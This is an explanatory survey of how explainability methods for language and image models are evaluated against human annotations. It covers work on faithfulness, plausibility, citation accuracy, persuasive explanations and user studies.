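When a language model answers a question from supplied documents, evaluators can score an explainer against the sentences that human annotators marked as supporting the answer, such as those in HotpotQA.

A model may be able to answer a question without the documents. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 with the documents, 0.85 without the marked sentences, and 0.80 with no documents. Deleting the marked sentences lowers the probability by only 0.05, but removing all the documents lowers it by only 0.10. Because the model's answer depends so little on the documents, the question is a poor test of any explainer, whatever its agreement score. The evaluator should ask every question once without the documents and set aside those the model can still answer.

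Replacing a fact can show more clearly whether an answer came from the documents or from the model's memory. If a supporting sentence gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, the evaluator can change the year to 1947 everywhere in the documents. A model that answers "1947" took the year from the text, while one that still answers "1932" probably remembered it. The test isn't perfect, because the model may treat a document differently when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

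Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, studied how to compute importances for long documents quickly. The importance of a sentence is the fall in the log-probability of the model's answer when the sentence is missing:

log *p*(answer | question, all sentences) − log *p*(answer | question, all sentences except this one)

The exact method runs the model once for every sentence, and the HotpotQA texts average 41 sentences. *AttriBoT* saves time by reusing earlier computations and by testing whole paragraphs first, then skipping the sentences in unimportant ones. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to score the larger model's answer. The main target was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Its sentence importances correlated at 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, and at 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter one.

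The approximations could be 300 times faster than the exact method, with only a 10% drop in average precision against the human marks. Liu and colleagues also report that the approximations stayed closer to the human marks than to the target model's own importances. They present this as a strength, and it is one for someone who wants to find supporting sentences quickly. But it is a problem for anyone using the marks to test faithfulness, because an approximation can move away from what the large model relied on, even to the point of analysing a different model, while its agreement with people hardly changes.

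The size of this effect is uncertain because the marks and the target's most important sentences are different sets, and average precision depends partly on how many sentences each set contains. The small models also behaved much like the large one, so this example is far less extreme than a word list made without any model.

Duplicates are common in this setting because a search system may retrieve the same fact from several documents. Liu and colleagues advise removing repeated material before computing importances, because deleting one copy would probably leave the answer unchanged. On HotpotQA, the summed importances of a paragraph's sentences correlated at 0.97 with the effect of deleting the whole paragraph. So overlap within paragraphs seems to be a minor problem there, though two paragraphs could still contain the same fact.

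### Sentences that matter together

When an answer depends on several sentences, as it often does in HotpotQA, scoring each sentence's importance doesn't show whether the model combined them. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced an explainer that looks for such combinations. It hides many subsets of the input and fits a formula to the model's outputs, with terms for groups of features as well as single ones. In the phrase "never fails to impress", it can score "never" and "fails" as a pair, while explainers that score single words may treat each as praise.

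The basic calculation for two sentences, A and B, needs four runs of the model:

interaction = *p*(both) − *p*(A only) − *p*(B only) + *p*(neither)

If the probability of the answer is 0.90 with both sentences and 0.20 in every other case, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.20 = +0.70, and the model needs both sentences. If either sentence alone also gives 0.90, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.20 = −0.70, and the model needs only one of them. Removing one sentence at a time would lower the probability by 0.70 in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

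Kang and colleagues tested *SPEX* against the human marks in HotpotQA, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They computed the share of sentences that annotators had marked in each of the ten strongest sentence combinations, and averaged the shares. *SPEX* scored higher than two other explainers that look for combinations. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest combination of three was exactly the three marked sentences.

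However, the marks don't record which sentences depend on each other. If annotators marked sentences A, B and C, an explanation that reports three separate influences gets a perfect score, and so does one that reports a single joint influence, although the two describe different behaviour. The score also ignores the sign of an interaction, so it can't distinguish sentences the model needed together from sentences that duplicate each other. It tests whether an explainer finds relevant sentences, but doesn't test the distinctive claim of *SPEX*, which is that it identifies interactions. Kang and colleagues also ran removal tests, which address that claim directly. *SPEX* predicted the models' outputs on new random deletions better than explainers that score single features, especially on long inputs.

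### Correct answers with the wrong citation

Many systems now ask the model to cite its source. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents. The model must answer each question and locate the supporting element, such as a paragraph or table, on the page. The strict score gives credit only when the answer and the citation are both correct.

| Model | Answer score (out of 100) | Strict score (out of 100) |
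|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first three models answer about equally well, but their strict scores range from 76.0 to 17.5. The gap between the columns is only roughly the share of correct answers with wrong citations, because the answer score gives partial credit, but it is far too large for partial credit to explain. Ma and colleagues call this problem of correct answers with wrong citations "attribution hallucination".

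A wrong citation doesn't prove that the model used the wrong passage. A citation is a self-explanation, and giving coordinates on a page is a separate skill from reading what is there. Qwen3.6-Plus may have read the right table and then reported its position badly. The citation is useless for verifying the answer either way, but someone studying what the model relied on needs to know whether it used the wrong passage or misreported the position of the right one.

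The benchmark's ground truth comes from hiding evidence from a model, not from human annotators. Ma and colleagues hid one candidate element at a time from a strong model and labelled the element "crucial" if the model could no longer answer correctly. They dropped questions for which no single element was crucial, which also removed many questions with duplicated evidence. To exclude questions that need no documents, they discarded those that one large Qwen model could answer from memory.

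These labels come closer than human marks to recording what a model relied on, but they describe the models that Ma and colleagues used to build the dataset. Another model may produce an answer from its training that the Qwen model couldn't, or take it from a different passage. An evaluator can produce labels for the model under test by hiding or rewriting each passage and recording whether the model's answer changes. The same runs can also show that the model used the right evidence but cited the wrong place, if its answer changes when the crucial passage is hidden but not when the cited one is.

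## When agreement with people is a sensible goal

An evaluator may want to check whether explanations agree with human annotations, even though this can't replace a test of what the model relied on. People have to understand an explanation before they can use it, and an explanation that conflicts with an expert's judgement can reveal a fault in the model.

### Two arguments for agreement

Some explanations are too hard to read to be useful. Before the user study described below, Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because a pilot showed that their maps were too noisy to help anyone. A noisy map may accurately describe a network that responds to scattered pixels, but few people could act on it. Implausible explanations can also make a good system less credible. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an image-classification study in which people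 who saw implausible explanations underestimated the system's accuracy, compared with people who saw plausible ones.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a faithful explanation can be too technical, or too far from the user's task, to support a decision, but that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. On this view, the evaluator should establish faithfulness first, then use agreement with people to choose among the explainers that pass. For example, an explainer that reports "the cast is wonderful" as one phrase may be as faithful as one that scores every fragment of "wonderful" separately, and it is much easier to read.

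The annotations should then come from people like the intended users. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that medical terminology in an explanation may convince a lay reader, while a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning.

The other argument is that comparing explanations with human judgement can reveal faults in the model. If a faithful explainer highlights the timestamp on an X-ray, a radiologist can see at once that something is wrong. Disagreements are the useful cases, so this argument gives no reason to prefer explainers that agree more with people. A disagreement doesn't always mean the model is at fault, since experts can miss real patterns.

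### The case against plausibility as a criterion

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explainers. It cites a review of papers that introduced new explainers between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of twelve criteria.

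They argue that an explanation can be understandable without agreeing with people. Suppose a network recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A heat map of the flower may puzzle people, but a caption saying that the network used the flower makes the explanation clear, even though it still doesn't match the annotations of anyone who marked the bee.

They also argue that once the explanation is given, plausibility adds no information about faithfulness, because the evaluator computes plausibility from the explanation and the human marks alone. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out the two scores rising and falling together across many explanations, as they do when a model nearly always uses the marked words.

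Jin and colleagues' most serious objection concerns plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which they call misleading explanations. A convincing explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a person working with a model can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

A simple version of the argument uses four quantities. The model is right with probability *A*, and the person working alone is right with probability *H*. The person accepts a share *α* of the model's correct answers and a share *β* of its wrong ones, and otherwise solves the case alone. If the person is equally good at both kinds of case, then

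team accuracy = *Aα* + *H*[*A*(1 − *α*) + (1 − *A*)(1 − *β*)].

When *α* and *β* are equal, this reduces to *αA* + (1 − *α*)*H*, a weighted average of *A* and *H*, which can't exceed the larger of them. With *A* = 0.80 and *H* = 0.70:

| Explanations | *α* | *β* | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly convincing for every answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.780 |
| Very convincing for every answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.795 |
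| Convincing mainly for correct answers | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.844 |

Making every explanation more convincing brings the team's score closer to the model's own score of 0.80 but never above it. The team outperforms the model only if people reject wrong answers more often than correct ones.

In practice, people also reject answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants who saw an ordinary photograph with the network's label and confidence, but no explanation, correctly judged whether the label was right an estimated 84.8% of the time. An automatic rule based on confidence alone was right 80.8% of the time. The participants could look at the photograph and see that the label was wrong. The theorem does not account for this, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only the simplest form of collaboration.

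### Evidence from brain scans

Jin and colleagues used data from 35 neurosurgeons to test whether people are more likely to accept a model's answer when its explanation is plausible. Each surgeon graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They gave a first opinion, saw the model's grade with a heat map, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how well the map matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it didn't.

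The direction of causation is uncertain. A surgeon who already agreed with the grade may have viewed the map more favourably, and many would have reached the same grade without it. Jin and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for the difficulty of each scan, but the adjustment doesn't rule out either possibility.

They also compared sixteen explainers on a tumour-grading task, measuring plausibility as the share of the highlighted area that fell inside tumour outlines drawn by people. Explainers with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. This follows almost automatically, because the model's errors were the same for every explainer, and an explainer that highlights the tumour more often overall will usually also highlight it more often when the model is wrong.

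Some of those explanations may also have been faithful, since a network can rely on the tumour and still assign the wrong grade. An explanation that accurately shows this reliance may still mislead the surgeon. Jin and colleagues treat faithfulness and avoiding misleading explanations as separate goals, and they acknowledge that their sixteen explainers differed in faithfulness.

Jin and colleagues accept plausibility as an intermediate measurement. If people use explanations to decide whether to trust an answer, the evaluator can measure how strongly plausibility correlates with the answer's correctness. A high correlation means that an odd-looking explanation is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. In Jin and colleagues' earlier work on brain tumours, sixteen explainers reached correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4. This calculation is easy enough to run before a user study, but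 they don't consider it a replacement for one.

### Whether agreement predicts how well users do

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 320 lay participants. Each participant saw photographs with the network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. About half worked on everyday categories from ImageNet and half on dog breeds. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly, and the remaining third had small alterations designed to make it fail.

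Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a map from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, a map of the most noticeable object, or three similar training photographs from the predicted class. A separate network made the object map without using the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
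| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences among the three kinds of map were not statistically significant, so a map unrelated to the classifier served people about as well as an explanation of it. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar photographs made participants less accurate. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, similar photographs again did better than Grad-CAM, by 76.7% to 68.0%.

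The researchers then took 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset and scored the Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps against boxes that people had drawn. They used the pointing game, IoU, and a localisation score that counts a map as correct if a box around its highlighted area has an IoU above 0.5 with the human box. For each explainer, they correlated these scores with participants' accuracy on the same photographs.

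| Maps | Pointing game | IoU | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| The other three combinations | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.22, agreement accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. People often judged a label correctly even though the map had missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

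These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Some photographs had only two participants per explanation, which makes the measured accuracy noisy and pulls any correlation towards zero. The network was also right about every photograph in this part of the analysis, so participants were accurate whenever they accepted its label, and the correlations can't show whether agreement helps or hinders people in catching errors.

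*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Some found benefits, but the maps often made no difference or made people perform worse. The maps usually helped people judge the image only where the model was right, and usually helped them judge the model, for instance by predicting its output, only where it was wrong. The choice of explainer made surprisingly little difference. An evaluator who wants to know whether explanations help therefore has to test them on the task that users will do.

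### Whether more faithful explanations help more

If agreement is a poor guide to usefulness, faithfulness might be a better one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 participants and a simulated AI. Each participant saw a wavy curve with part of it highlighted and predicted whether the AI would put it in class A or B. The class depended on whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the highlighting was the only clue to which stretch mattered.

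The researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch, and gave each participant only one version. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the relevant stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
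| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Reducing overlap from 100% to 70% clearly harmed understanding, and reducing it further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Large errors in an explanation therefore matter to users, but a small gain on a faithfulness measure may not. Even with perfect explanations, 28 of 51 people got fewer than 80% of their predictions right.

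Participants' own reports would have overstated how well they understood the AI. At 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how it worked, although as a group they did little better than chance.

The experiment can't separate faithfulness from agreement, because the simulated AI always followed the true rule. An annotator who knew the rule would have marked exactly the stretch that the AI used. Baer and colleagues propose a further study in which the AI sometimes follows a wrong rule, to test whether people notice when a correct explanation reveals flawed reasoning, as auditors hope they will.

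### Explanations that persuade

Misleading explanations are a particular concern with language models, which can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to common-sense questions. Reading a model's argument for or against an answer shifted the ratings, sometimes towards implausible answers. An evaluator who asks people to judge an answer after reading the explanation is therefore partly measuring persuasion. Marks that annotators made beforehand aren't affected by the explanation.

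In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the more an explanation convinced users that an answer was right, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. When asked which explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, users gave the highest ratings to those produced independently of its reasoning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on the AI without making their decisions more accurate on average.

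Other experiments had better results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools.

| Shown to participants | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
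| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, although participants still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026) likewise found that explanations in a fact-checking task didn't increase reliance on wrong advice. The explanations quoted the relevant evidence and described how it related to the verdict.

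In these two tasks, people could check the explanation against either the text of the question or the quoted evidence. That may be why the explanations helped, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The same reason would fit the photograph results, where people did well on everyday objects and badly on dog breeds they couldn't tell apart.

### Training a model to match the marks

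Explanation-guided learning also uses agreement as a training target. Jin and colleagues accept that this may teach a model better features, but point out that it does not improve a fixed explainer, whose procedure stays the same.

It may not change the model's reasoning much either. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a sentiment classifier on single sentences with a penalty for disagreeing with human marks. They then scored it with explainers not used in training, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network. If the classifier had come to rely on the marked words, those explainers should have shown it too.

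The table gives results before and after adding the penalty. Agreement is a ranking score with a maximum of 100, and the last column shows how well the classifier did on full film reviews, which weren't in its training data.

| Explainer used for the penalty | Its agreement | Agreement of DecompX | F1 on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.5 → 58.4 | 91.0 → 93.1 |
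| Attention across all layers, strict limit | 27.9 → 89.1 | 58.5 → 76.9 | 91.0 → 89.6 |

In the first row, the trained explainer's agreement with people improved greatly, while DecompX's hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier satisfied the penalty without relying more on the marked words. This is possible because the lower layers mix information from all the words, so by the last layer the position of a marked word can carry information about unmarked ones. Attention to that position is therefore weak evidence of which words mattered.

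The second row shows the result of covering all the layers and forcing the disagreement to stay low. The DecompX scores now changed as well, so reliance on the marked words probably did increase, but the classifier became less accurate on the film reviews and three other collections. Greater reliance on the marks therefore can't explain the improvement in the first row, which came largely from having fewer training runs that turned out badly.

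Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found a similar mismatch in chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using data in which 90% of the ill patients had been X-rayed from the same direction, then tested them on data with the pattern reversed. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a network scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

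| Training method | AUC on reversed data | IoU of gradient map with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle all pixels outside the boxes | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Keep internal activations the same when those pixels are shuffled | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise gradients outside the boxes | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The ordinary network did worse than guessing because it had learned the direction of the X-ray. The third method raised the AUC to 0.68, so its network must have depended much less on the direction. Yet its map agreed with the experts slightly less than before. The last method produced the best agreement, but its network did no better than guessing. That agreement also held only for maps made with gradients. When the researchers covered parts of the image instead, the IoU was 0.08, the same as for the ordinary network.

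The experts' boxes were useful in training. Viviano and colleagues compared four methods with ordinary training on masked or full images, and three of them achieved a higher AUC. But agreement with the boxes didn't show which networks had improved. The benefit also depended on the shortcut. When the direction of the X-ray was unrelated to disease, ordinary training did best, with an AUC of 0.76. The researchers caution that they used small samples and extreme shifts between training and test data.

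Later results are just as uneven. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models to attend to the text that people had marked in 14 versions of text-classification tasks. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, but only about 10 of these gains were consistent across three training runs. The clearest success was BERT's detection of arguments on unfamiliar topics, where its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

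*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Training them only on people's verdicts made their stated reasons less consistent with human reasons. Adding human reasons to the training raised consistency by 12.13% on familiar data but only 1.4% on unfamiliar data. The measure compares written reasons, which, like any self-explanation, may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

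### What an evaluator may claim

How an evaluator should use agreement with people depends on what they want to know. For each purpose, the table gives an additional test and an example of a sentence that the results could support. The figures in these sentences are invented.

| Purpose | Is agreement suitable? | Added test | A fair sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing explainers | Only to choose among explainers that are about equally faithful | Removal or planted-cue tests on the same model | "A and B did equally well in the deletion tests, and A's explanations were closer to the annotators' marks." |
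| Auditing a model | Yes, if the explainer has passed a separate faithfulness test; low agreement shows which cases to inspect | Remove or change the unexpected feature and see whether the output changes | "The explanations highlighted the studio's name in 60 reviews, and deleting it changed the prediction in 45 of them." |
| Serving users | Not on its own | A user study with right and wrong predictions and a group that sees no explanations | "With explanations, participants accepted 90% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones; without them, 88% and 60%." |
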